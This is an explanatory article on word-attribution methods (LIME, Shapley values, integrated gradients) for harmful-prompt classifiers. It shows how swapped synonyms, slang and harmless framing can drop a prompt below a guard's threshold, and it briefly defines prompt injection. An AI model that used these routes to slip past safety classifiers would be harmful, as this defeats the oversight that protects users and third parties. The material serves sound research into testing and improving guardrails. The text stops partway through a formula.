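# Word-level explanations of harmful-prompt classifiers when the harmful vocabulary changes

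## Prompt classifiers, highlighted words and the problem of new vocabulary

A prompt classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that labels a prompt safe or unsafe before a language model answers it. It outputs a label, usually with a score and sometimes with the name of the policy that the prompt appears to break. Some classifiers also come with an explanation, commonly a highlight that marks the words in the prompt that pushed the decision towards "unsafe". Highlights are quick to read. However, people can ask for the same harmful thing in many different words, and no training set contains all of them.

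The classifier turns a prompt *x* into a score σ(*x*) between 0 and 1, the operator picks a threshold τ, and the system flags the prompt if σ(*x*) ≥ τ. A low threshold blocks many harmless prompts (false positives), while a high one lets harmful prompts through (false negatives). Operators usually want few false positives, but this can mean missing many harmful prompts. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, compared two guards at a threshold where only 1% of harmless inputs trigger a flag. A small classifier of 395 million parameters caught 44.8% of the harmful inputs, and a guard that writes out its reasoning first caught 10.1%. Where a miss could be catastrophic, operators accept more false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched its Fable 5 model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, then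 retrained the classifier in the summer of 2026, cutting biology-related blocks by about 85%.

Most classifiers learn from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional procedure, in which people collect thousands of safe and unsafe texts and label them under a written policy. The classifier isn't given the policy, so training has to recover it from whatever the unsafe texts have in common. If nearly every example of theft contains the word "steal", the word predicts the label well, and the classifier will learn to rely on it. OpenAI's alternative is a model that takes the written policy as an input and reasons about it. That model is slow, and OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. For its own products, OpenAI first runs smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content the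 reasoning model should examine.

Systems handle flagged prompts in different ways. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes one design that replaces the answer with a fixed refusal and another that adds a written reason to the refusal. It proposes a third, in which the guard's label and reason are placed before the user's prompt and the language model uses them as advice when it answers, so the explanation goes first to another model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request to the Fable models, and most blocked requests go to a less capable model, with a notice to the user. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so a block can come from text that the user never typed, and finding the reason may require searching a lot of text.

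People use explanations for different jobs. A reviewer decides whether a prompt was rightly blocked. A developer finds the cause of a false alarm and repairs the training data. An auditor checks, usually over many cases, whether blocks follow the organisation's policy or the law. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, name safety reviewers, auditors and domain experts as likely readers. Pan, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inject Detection with Generative Explanation as an Investigative Tool*, write for security investigators, who must find a few attacks among many benign prompts. They checked the quality of the written explanations with ten prompts and three raters, which is too few to show much. The reviewer's job does exist in practice, since Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives security professionals wider access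 to its models, requires human review of automated safety flags by default.

At present, these readers often get something coarser than a highlight. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier blocks a request from a developer's software, the response names a policy area. A sample response in the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud service, adds one sentence saying that the request triggered restrictions on cyber content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a classifier that returns a policy category with a confidence score, so that an operator can send doubtful cases to human review and count errors by category. A developer can learn from a category which rule the prompt supposedly broke, but needs a highlight or something like it to learn which words led to that decision.

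### "Steal", "pilfer" and "swipe"

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on prompts in which "steal" occurs often, nearly always in requests labelled "unsafe", and "pilfer" and "swipe" never occur. A user types "How can I steal my flatmate's passwords?" The classifier scores the prompt 0.93, well above the threshold of 0.5, and the system blocks it. The reviewer who opens the case sees a word attribution, which is a set of scores measuring how much each word moved the classifier towards its decision. "Steal" has a score of 0.55, "passwords" has 0.25, and the other words are close to zero. (All these numbers are invented.) Methods such as LIME and Shapley values produce such scores for an existing classifier, and some guardrails highlight words themselves. Islam and Surdeanu's guardrail, for example, highlights "hack", "steal" and "personal data" in a request to break into an account.

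The next day two more requests arrive, identical to the first except that one has "pilfer" and the other "swipe" in place of "steal". Both words are unseen terms, meaning words or phrases absent from the data on which developers trained the classifier for its task. Developers commonly start from a language model already pretrained on a huge body of general text, so an unseen term need not be new to that model, and "pilfer" very probably occurs in that text. In this example the two words are also substitutes, since each replaces a familiar harmful word without changing the request's meaning. A real training set would probably include "swipe" in harmless prompts about touchscreens and bank cards, so only its thieving sense would be new, but this example assumes the word is absent altogether.

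A substitute is a narrow kind of change that is easily confused with others. A request for help forging a passport introduces a new harm as well as new words, so a classifier that misses it may lack coverage of the topic as well as the vocabulary. A disguised spelling such as "st3al" hides a familiar word, and encoding hides it more thoroughly. The encoding alone may also cause a block. Anthropic warns users of one older model that Base64 strings and even harmless git commit hashes can trigger its filters. Slang is a borderline case. Huang and colleagues group it with typos as natural noise in harmless prompts, but "swipe" for "steal" is also slang, and in a request for someone's passwords it carries the whole harmful meaning.

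When interpreting the evidence, it matters most to separate changes in format from changes in vocabulary. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on 18 collections of malicious and benign prompts. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, one classifier ranked a random malicious prompt above a random benign one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin tested on a collection left out of training, the figure fell to 91.2%. The classifier had partly learned the look of each collection, such as email formatting. Because a held-out collection differs in source, format and topic as well as vocabulary, a drop like this doesn't isolate the effect of new words.

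*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that small paraphrases which keep a text's meaning can move it across a guard model's threshold and flip its label. This is good reason to expect a classifier to have trouble with "pilfer". But the paraphrased texts were language models' answers, not users' prompts, and a paraphrase may change word order and tone as well as vocabulary, so the flips may not be due to new words alone.

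### Two questions about one explanation

According to the explanation, the classifier flagged the first prompt mainly because of the word "steal". Read literally, this explanation doesn't apply to the "pilfer" prompt, which doesn't contain "steal". The reviewer could also read it more broadly, as a sign that the classifier reacts to words for taking things without permission, in which case "pilfer" should trigger a flag too. The highlight doesn't show which reading is right, because a classifier that depends on the string "steal" and one that depends on the idea of theft can produce exactly the same highlight for the first prompt.

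The other question is whether a new explanation, computed for the "pilfer" prompt itself, is accurate. It may be accurate even if the old explanation was no help. For example, the classifier might flag the new prompt because of "passwords", and the new attribution might correctly put nearly all the weight on that word. The reviewer can also guess correctly from the "steal" case that "pilfer" will trigger a flag, and then receive a new attribution that misstates why it did. Evidence on one question is therefore not evidence on the other, although the phrase "the explanations generalise" is used for both.

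Reviewers also get a fresh explanation of a flag only if the classifier flags the prompt. If the "pilfer" prompt scores 0.41, the language model receives it as an ordinary request, and no highlight reaches the review queue. An engineer can still run an attribution method on that prompt, because the methods work on any score, but the result would explain why the prompt passed, and somebody would first have to suspect a miss. A reviewer who reads only flagged prompts therefore sees new vocabulary only where the classifier has caught it, and could see sensible highlights on twenty "pilfer" prompts while two hundred others went through unnoticed.

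### Three senses of "useful"

An explanation can be useful because it reflects what the classifier used. This property is usually called faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will always depart from the model on some inputs. They therefore consider perfect faithfulness unattainable and suggest asking how faithful a method is on particular tasks or in particular regions of the input space. Looking at regions of the input space suits the present problem, because a method might be faithful enough on prompts full of familiar words but much less faithful on prompts with unseen ones. Faithfulness is hard to measure in either case because nobody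 can observe a model's decision process directly. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, researchers rely on indirect tests whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

An explanation can also be useful because it is plausible, meaning that it matches what a person would mark. Most people asked to underline the harmful part of the second request would underline "pilfer" and "passwords", and a highlight is more plausible the more closely it agrees with their choices. People can judge this without access to the classifier, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness.

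In the third sense, an explanation is useful if it lets a reader predict other decisions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines this precisely for explanations written in ordinary sentences, and the definition applies equally well to highlighted words. A person sees an input, the model's output and the explanation, then either predicts what the model will do with a different input or concludes that there is no basis for a guess. A good explanation should support guesses about many unseen inputs, and those guesses should be right. The test also needs a baseline. Even without an explanation, most people would expect a safety classifier to flag a request for a flatmate's passwords, so a correct guess about "pilfer" does not by itself show that the highlight helped. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) provides this baseline by having the same predictor guess once without the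 explanation and once with it.

Researchers draw the line between faithfulness and predictability in different places. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) mentions a view on which predictability is a special case of faithfulness. For new vocabulary it is safer to keep the two separate, as the running example shows. The highlight on "steal" in the first prompt may be entirely faithful, and any reader would find it plausible, but the reviewer still can't predict from it how the classifier will treat "pilfer".

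If the classifier does flag the "pilfer" prompt, but almost entirely because of "passwords", then a highlight on "passwords" alone is faithful. It is also rather implausible, because it skips the word that makes the request a theft. It is still useful to a developer, who now has a reason to check whether the classifier also flags "How can I reset my passwords?" A highlight on "pilfer" would look better but be unfaithful, and the reviewer would stop investigating, believing that the classifier had recognised the new word. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. They say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

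Something like this already occurs in guards that write out their reasons. Na had one such guard generate its reasoning repeatedly for the same inputs, and the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of them. A simple readout of the guard's internal state put its confidence in "harmful" at roughly 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. Na concludes that the reasoning justifies a verdict the model has already reached. The written reasons might still name the right words, but the process doesn't guarantee it. Na adds that an operator may still reasonably want a readable rationale for an audit.

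Highlights that help people with their work aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on. The same could be true of a review team that clears its queue faster with highlights, and nobody could tell from its speed whether the classifier had used "pilfer", "passwords" or neither.

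## How a classifier scores a harmful word it was not trained on

Whether the "pilfer" prompt gets past the classifier depends on how the classifier turns words into numbers. The simplest design counts words. Training gives each word in the vocabulary one weight, and the classifier adds up the weights of the words it finds in a prompt *x*:

log-odds(*x*) = *b* + Σⱼ *β*ⱼ *c*ⱼ(*x*)

Here *c*ⱼ(*x*) is how often word *j* occurs, *β*ⱼ is its weight and *b* is a constant. The function 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)) turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1, and log-odds of zero give a score of 0.5. Developers usually adjust the counts with TF-IDF. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) explains that TF-IDF reduces the count of a word that most prompts contain and raises the count of a rare one.

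An unseen word has no entry in this sum, so its weight is effectively zero. The "pilfer" prompt gets whatever score its other words produce, and the classifier may still flag it if "passwords" has a large enough weight. Many word-count classifiers also count pairs of neighbouring words, in which case replacing "steal" with "pilfer" also removes the entries for "I steal" and "steal my". Even a word that occurs in the training data may have no weight. Shire and Kim (2026) dropped every word and pair that occurred in fewer than two training texts when they trained a word-count classifier in *PIDS-Bench*.

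### A toy model with word vectors

Another design gives each word a vector, a list of numbers learned from a large amount of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The classifier learns a weight for each position in the vector instead of for each word, so it can score any word that has a vector, even if the word was not in its training prompts.

A toy model shows the difference. Unlike the classifier in the running example, it scores the theft word alone and ignores the rest of the prompt. Each word has a vector *e* of two invented numbers. The first is high for words that often occur in talk of taking things, and the second is high for words common in harmless everyday text. (Real vectors have hundreds of positions, and few of them have such a tidy meaning.) From training prompts that contain "steal" but neither substitute, the classifier has learned

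log-odds = −2 + *w*·*e*, with *w* = (4, −2).

For "steal" this gives −2 + 4 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.2, which corresponds to a score of 0.77. The last column of the table comes from a word-count model with the same constant and a weight of 3.2 for "steal".

| Word | Vector | Log-odds | Score | Cosine similarity to "steal" | Word-count score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steal | (0.9, 0.2) | 1.2 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
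| pilfer | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| swipe | (0.7, 0.5) | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the word-count model misses both substitutes. The vector model catches "pilfer" but misses "swipe", although "swipe" has a cosine similarity of 0.92 to "steal". Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and treats every direction alike, but the classifier weights some directions much more heavily than others. The log-odds fall by 1.4 from "steal" to "swipe", and the difference in their second numbers accounts for 0.6 of that drop. If "swipe" had the same second number as "steal", it would score 0.60 and be flagged. A word at (0.9, −0.2), with hardly any innocent use, would be slightly less similar to "steal" than "swipe" is, at 0.91, but would score 0.88, higher than "steal" itself. So a developer can't tell from a list of near-synonyms which ones the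 classifier will catch.

"Swipe" is harder to catch than "pilfer" because a fixed word vector blends all of a word's uses in the text it was trained on, and most uses of "swipe" are harmless. The same problem arises with "lift", "pinch" and "nick". Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would catch "swipe", but the toy model gives the word the same score in every prompt, so it would also flag questions about how to swipe left. Adding the word to the training data may make detection worse. If "swipe" occurs there only in harmless prompts, a word-count model will probably learn a negative weight for it. With a weight of −1, the score for the prompt that uses it to mean "steal" would fall from 0.12 to 0.05.

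### Fragments of words

Most current prompt classifiers are transformers, neural networks that process text as words and pieces of words. A tokeniser splits the text into pieces from a fixed list. Common words are usually kept whole, while rarer ones are split, so "pilfer" might become "pil" and "fer". Each piece has a vector, so the network receives vectors for every word, even an invented one.

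Fragments help most with new forms of a familiar word. A classifier can use what it learned about "steal" to score "stealing", but a word's spelling rarely helps identify its synonyms. The same is true of models that count short runs of characters instead of whole words. In runs of three to five characters, "steal" contains "ste", "tea", "eal", "stea", "teal" and "steal". The harmless word "stealth" contains all six, while "pilfer" and "swipe" contain none. "Swipe" does contain "wipe", so its score would reflect whatever the classifier had learned from prompts about wiping counters or hard drives. Character runs can still be useful. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a classifier that used them was the best of four that saw only the prompt's text, ahead of one that used single words and one that added word pairs.

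### Context

Each layer of a transformer updates the fragments' vectors with information from the surrounding text, so "swipe" near "passwords" ends up with a different vector from "swipe" near "left". Suppose, in the toy model, that the first context moves the vector to (0.8, 0.3) and the second to (0.2, 0.8). The scores become 0.65 and 0.06, and the classifier gets both right. But if someone asks how to pilfer passwords "for a novel I'm writing", and this moves "pilfer" to (0.6, 0.5), the score drops to 0.35 and the classifier misses a word that it flagged in isolation.

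Many guards also compress the whole prompt into a single vector before scoring it. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, describe one that runs locally and fast. An embedding model with 33 million parameters produces a vector **h**ᵢ for each of the prompt's *n* tokens, and the guard averages them:

**e** = (1/*n*) Σᵢ **h**ᵢ

It then scales the result to length one, and a small classifier computes the score. The simplest of the seven classifiers tested is a logistic regression of the same form as the toy model, with 384 numbers instead of two. If replacing "steal" with "pilfer" changed only that word's vector, from **h** to **h′**, the average would move by (**h′** − **h**)/*n*, which in a twenty-token prompt is a twentieth of the change in the word's vector. In a real transformer the neighbouring vectors shift too, so the effect may be larger or smaller. Still, because of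 the averaging, a single word, familiar or not, often has less effect in a long prompt.

Harmless wording around a harmful request can therefore hide it from a classifier. Ahmed and colleagues tested their best classifier on 60 prompts that framed harmful requests as research or education. At the default threshold of 0.25, it caught none of them. They report that a threshold of 0.03 would have caught all 60 without flagging any of 2,000 harmless prompts. This claim is less believable than the misses because it is hard to reconcile with their other results. They give 0.027 as the highest score of any harmless test prompt, yet the precision they report at 0.25 implies that about 120 harmless prompts scored above that threshold.

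Context can also lead a classifier to flag a prompt for a poor reason. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts malicious, depending on the model and the dataset. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts from two of the datasets, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes evidently relied heavily on the form of the request. A classifier like this might well flag "How can I pilfer my flatmate's passwords?", but it might also flag the question with almost any other verb in place of "pilfer".

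Evidence from hate-speech detection suggests that this dependence on context comes partly from the training data. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) point out that comparisons with terrorists are often aimed at Muslims, so a model may fail to recognise the same insult when it is aimed at someone else. They generated about 364,000 synthetic posts in which each insult or threat occurs equally often with every target. A model trained on ordinary posts to find threatening speech had an F1 score (which combines the share of cases found with the share of detections that are right) of 73.8 out of 100 on posts of the same kind, but only 56.6 on the synthetic ones. The synthetic posts are noisy, but noise alone can't explain the gap, because a model trained on a sample of them scored 76.1 on other synthetic posts and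 73.0 on the ordinary ones. This suggests varying the words around a harmful term in a prompt classifier's training data, as well as adding synonyms for the term, though the study did not test prompts.

### Familiar from pretraining

The vectors in the toy model were given. In practice they come from pretraining, and "pilfer" lies close to "steal" because people have used the two words in similar sentences. Some developers, like Ahmed and colleagues, keep the pretrained model fixed and train only a classifier on top. Others fine-tune the whole network on labelled prompts. Fine-tuning can directly adjust the stored vector of "steal", but not the vectors of word fragments that never occur in the training prompts. It can improve the score for "pilfer" only through the layers that all words share, and only to the extent that pretraining has already placed "pilfer" near "steal".

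Experiments in 2022 measured how much familiarity with words from pretraining can inflate the test results of T5, a language model pretrained on about a trillion tokens of web text. The task was to translate sentences into logical formulas. Certain words occurred only once in the fine-tuning data, in one grammatical role, and the test used them in another. For example, "hedgehog" might be the subject of a training sentence and the object of a test sentence. T5 got about 83% of the test right, but it had almost certainly seen "hedgehog" as an object many times during pretraining, which made the test easier than it looked. The researchers then replaced these words with made-up ones such as "bahufowu", after checking that they did not occur in the pretraining text, and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy fell to between 64% and 69%. When they instead gave each word a new vector not learned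 in pretraining, accuracy fell to between 6% and 32%.

In that last condition, a smaller T5 with no pretraining reached 75%, against 28% for the fully pretrained version, so it is unlikely that the task had simply become too hard. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment and also found that scores dropped sharply for pretrained models when the words were new to them, but not for models without pretraining.

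The size of these drops doesn't carry over to prompt classifiers. Writing formulas is a different task from assigning a label, and each made-up word appeared at least once in fine-tuning, unlike an unseen term. A deployed classifier is also unlikely to use brand-new vectors, since its tokeniser would break a new word into existing fragments. But the general point does apply. As Calabrese and colleagues point out for hate speech, treating an expression as unknown merely because it is absent from the training set overstates how well a pretrained model generalises.

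A developer can use a test made up of dictionary synonyms to learn whether the classifier will catch words like "pilfer", and for that purpose it doesn't matter if the knowledge came from pretraining. But the test will overestimate how well the classifier catches slang that people coin next year. Such slang is much closer to "bahufowu" than to "pilfer", so the classifier would have only word fragments and context to go on. Reporting results for the two kinds of word separately would help, and a developer could roughly sort them by checking whether each test word was in wide use before the pretraining data ended.

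### Word counts against embeddings

If vectors and pretraining help as described, classifiers that use them should hold up better than word counts when familiar vocabulary is missing. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) contains one of the more direct comparisons. The word-count model is a TF-IDF classifier with 10,000 words and word pairs. The other classifier is a probe trained on the activations of one Qwen language model and carried over to a smaller one without new labels. Lee and Kondor tested both on a standard test set, on the same set without texts containing any of the 50 most predictive words, and on a balanced set in which harmful and harmless texts had similar vocabulary. The table gives AUROC, the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

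| Task | Classifier | Standard test | Without the 50 words | Matched vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Word count | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| Toxicity | Probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Jailbreaking | Word count | 0.982 | – | 0.828 |
| Jailbreaking | Probe | 0.934 | – | 0.778 |
| Moderation | Word count | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.725 |
| Moderation | Probe | 0.836 | 0.907 | 0.767 |

On toxicity, as expected, the word-count model lost 15 points without the telling words, while the probe lost nothing. With only 25 labelled examples, the word-count model fell to 0.508, essentially chance. The probe also depends partly on vocabulary, since it lost 10 points on the matched set. On moderation, the probe's advantage without the 50 words is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.72 to 1.00.

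For jailbreaking, by contrast, the word-count model did better on both tests that could be run. The table has blanks because every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of the 50 words, so removing prompts with those words left no positive examples to score. But this describes only one dataset. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started from 161,430 harmful jailbreak-style prompts and repeatedly kept the half that a TF-IDF classifier separated least well from harmless ones. After further checks, 13,527 prompts remained, so there are many harmful prompts whose words alone don't identify them as harmful.

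Lee and Kondor's test also differs from the "pilfer" case because they removed texts with familiar words and did not rewrite any. The toxic texts that remained may have contained other words that the training data covered well, and none was a copy of a familiar request with one word changed. The probe's result of 0.969 is encouraging, but the test did not measure how well the probe handles substituted words.

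Other comparisons show a smaller advantage for pretrained models, or none. Shire and Kim trained three detectors on the same 27,093 examples to catch prompt injection, which is text written to override a system's instructions. On ordinary test data, the word-count model had an F1 score of 0.966, against 0.983 and 0.988 for two fine-tuned transformers, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. On 2,000 examples with medical, legal, financial or programming vocabulary, the word-count model scored 0.951 and DeBERTa 0.960, but DistilBERT fell to 0.889. On programming text, DistilBERT caught 43.5% of attacks, while the word-count model caught 91.6%. One possible reason the word-count model held up is that attackers need some way to say "ignore your instructions" whatever the subject, so the words that mattered most may have changed least. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*,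 also found transformers strongest overall, though a word-count model stayed competitive on a set of difficult examples.

For Polish safety classification, *Baszta* (2026) reports an average score across categories of 0.868 for a classifier using word and character counts and 0.911 for a fine-tuned transformer. On text from another source, the scores fell by around 40 points to 0.462 and 0.496, leaving the pretrained transformer about three points ahead. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), a study outside safety, separated repeated from novel text in spending records. Replacing TF-IDF with sentence embeddings raised accuracy on novel text from 29.2% to 34.8% in one collection and from 73.9% to 76.6% in another. The accuracy gap between repeated and novel text narrowed in all four comparisons but did not close in any of them.

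In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed and colleagues trained classifiers on 13,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data and 13,000 harmless instructions from AlpacaEval. On 4,568 test prompts, with the harmful ones drawn from other collections, their best classifier caught 95.9% of the harmful prompts. Logistic regression caught 94.7% and flagged 5.4% of the harmless ones. They take the low rate of false alarms as a sign that the embeddings capture intent and not just keywords, but they did not run a word-count model on the same data. Such a model can do very well on this sort of task. When Wang and colleagues paired a malicious dataset with a benign one and tested on held-out prompts from the same two sources, a classifier that counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate, close to the accuracy of the probes.

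Ahmed and colleagues could also have run a more direct test. Their test set includes 800 prompts made from 100 harmful instructions by translating them into another language and back and by replacing words with synonyms. Comparing recall on the synonym versions with recall on the originals would have come close to measuring the effect of replacing "steal" with "pilfer". They report only the combined result and list paraphrasing attacks as future work.

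## What word attributions compute

The simplest way to compute a word attribution is to delete a word and measure how far the output falls. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, write this leave-one-out score as

*a*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₋ᵢ)

where *x*₋ᵢ is the prompt without word *i*, and *f* is whichever output the method explains, either the score between 0 and 1 or the log-odds. If the 0.55 for "steal" in the running example came from this method, it would mean that deleting the word lowers the prompt's score from 0.93 to 0.38.

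Leave-one-out needs only one extra query per word, but it tests each word only with all the others still in place. In a prompt that contains both "steal" and "rob", deleting either may change almost nothing because the other still triggers the flag. Both words would then score near zero, even though together they caused the flag. LIME and Shapley values avoid this by testing many combinations of words.

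### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which uses nothing from the classifier except its outputs. For the prompt "How can I pilfer my flatmate's passwords?", it works as follows.

1. Delete random words. LIME picks at random how many words to keep and which ones. One sample might be "I pilfer passwords" and another "How can my flatmate's".
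2. Run the classifier on every sample and record the score.
3. Give each sample a weight that is larger the closer it is to the full prompt.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded scores from the words each sample contains.
5. Read off the coefficients. The coefficient of "pilfer" is its attribution.

The linear model is *g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*z*ⱼ, where *z*ⱼ is 1 if sample *z* contains word *j* and 0 if it doesn't. LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

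Σ_z π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]², with at most *K* of the *w*ⱼ different from zero.

LIME weights each sample *z* by π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/*h*²), where *D* is the distance between the sample and the prompt *x* (cosine distance for text) and *h* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME limits the explanation to *K* words to keep it short enough to read. It first selects these words with a regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, then fits the final coefficients for those words alone.

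Islam and Surdeanu applied LIME to a prompt classifier with 1,500 samples per prompt and *K* = 25. The "pilfer" prompt has seven words and so only 128 possible samples, and 1,500 draws would include nearly all of them. A twenty-word prompt has more than a million, so the explanation will depend partly on which ones LIME draws. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) varied the number of samples from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared the explanations with those from the default of 5,000. The text and classifier stayed the same, but average similarity to the default explanation was 16% to 28.5% below a perfect match, depending on the dataset. The differences were larger for longer documents, which matters for guards that also check files.

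LIME has a good record of exposing classifiers that rely on the wrong words. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts. For one post, LIME showed that the classifier had relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer could use LIME in the same way to find a harmless word that a prompt classifier treats as a sign of harm. New vocabulary doesn't affect this use, because it depends only on how the classifier treated the words present in the prompt.

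### Shapley values and a two-word case

LIME's coefficients depend on the weights in step 3, which its designers chose by judgement. Shapley values require fewer such choices. They come from the theory of how to divide a shared payoff among players. Here, each word is a player and the payoff is the classifier's output.

Suppose that only two words in the prompt matter, and that the classifier's score is 0.1 with neither word, 0.3 with "pilfer" alone, 0.2 with "passwords" alone and 0.9 with both. If "pilfer" is added first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, a gain of 0.2. If it is added second, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. Its Shapley value is the average of the two gains, 0.45. For "passwords" the gains are 0.1 and 0.6, which average 0.35. The two Shapley values add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with both words (0.9) and the score with neither (0.1).

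For a prompt whose words form the set *F*, the value of word *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other words. The first bracket is the share of all word orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*, and the second is the gain from adding *i* to *S*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, combined LIME, Shapley values and several other methods in a framework they named SHAP. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores plus a constant for the empty prompt add up to the model's output, a word absent from the input gets zero, and a word's score never falls when a change to the model makes that word's contribution larger. They also showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values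 if its weights are changed, which led to a faster approximation called Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP still relies on sampling, and according to *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026), both it and LIME vary noticeably between runs unless the user draws more samples.

Attributions depend on the method even when sampling plays no part. In the two-word case, leave-one-out gives "pilfer" 0.70 and "passwords" 0.60, which add up to 1.30, more than the total rise of 0.8. LIME gives 0.45 and 0.35 if all four samples have equal weight. With weights of 1 for the full prompt, 0.5 for each one-word sample and 0.25 for the empty one, it gives 0.53 and 0.43. A reviewer who compares attributions from two tools may therefore see a difference caused by the methods rather than the classifier.

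None of these pairs of numbers shows how the words interact. The next table lists scores for the two-word classifier in its first score column, followed by scores for two other classifiers.

| Words present | Needs both words | Adds the words up | Either word is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "pilfer" only | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| "passwords" only | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
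| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of "pilfer" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shapley value of "passwords" | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The three classifiers give the full prompt the same score and the same explanation. Suppose a user replaces "pilfer" with a slang word that the classifiers ignore, so only "passwords" raises the score. The classifiers then return 0.20, 0.45 and 0.70, and at a threshold of 0.5 only the last one flags the prompt. A reviewer can't tell from the explanation which classifier is in use, and so can't tell whether it would still block the reworded prompt.

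One remedy is to report a separate number for each pair of words. The natural choice here is the score with both words, minus the scores with each word alone, plus the score with neither. This gives 0.5, 0 and −0.5 for the three classifiers, which distinguishes them. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) mentions SHAP interaction values, which extend the idea to longer inputs. However, a twenty-word prompt has 190 pairs, too many to show by highlighting the text.

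*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that this problem arises much more generally. The result covers methods whose scores add up to the change in output from some baseline and that, when features don't interact, score each feature as if it were on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients, which is described below, both meet these conditions. For models as flexible as neural networks, two models can have the same scores and still behave in arbitrarily different ways when a feature changes. A user who predicts that behaviour from the scores alone has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing.

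Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is a worst-case result because it covers models that training would probably never produce. They also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, which contained tables and images but no text. The theorem does not apply to linear models. For other models, they recommend running the model many times on changed inputs. For a prompt classifier, this means replacing "steal" with "pilfer" and checking the score.

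### Integrated gradients

A developer with access to the classifier's parameters can use gradients instead of deleting words. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one number in a word's vector changes. It can be zero even for a feature that determined the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. When the input is 2, a small change has no effect, so the gradient is zero, although setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

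Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline that stands for the absence of any signal and moves to the actual input in a straight line, collecting gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ ] dα

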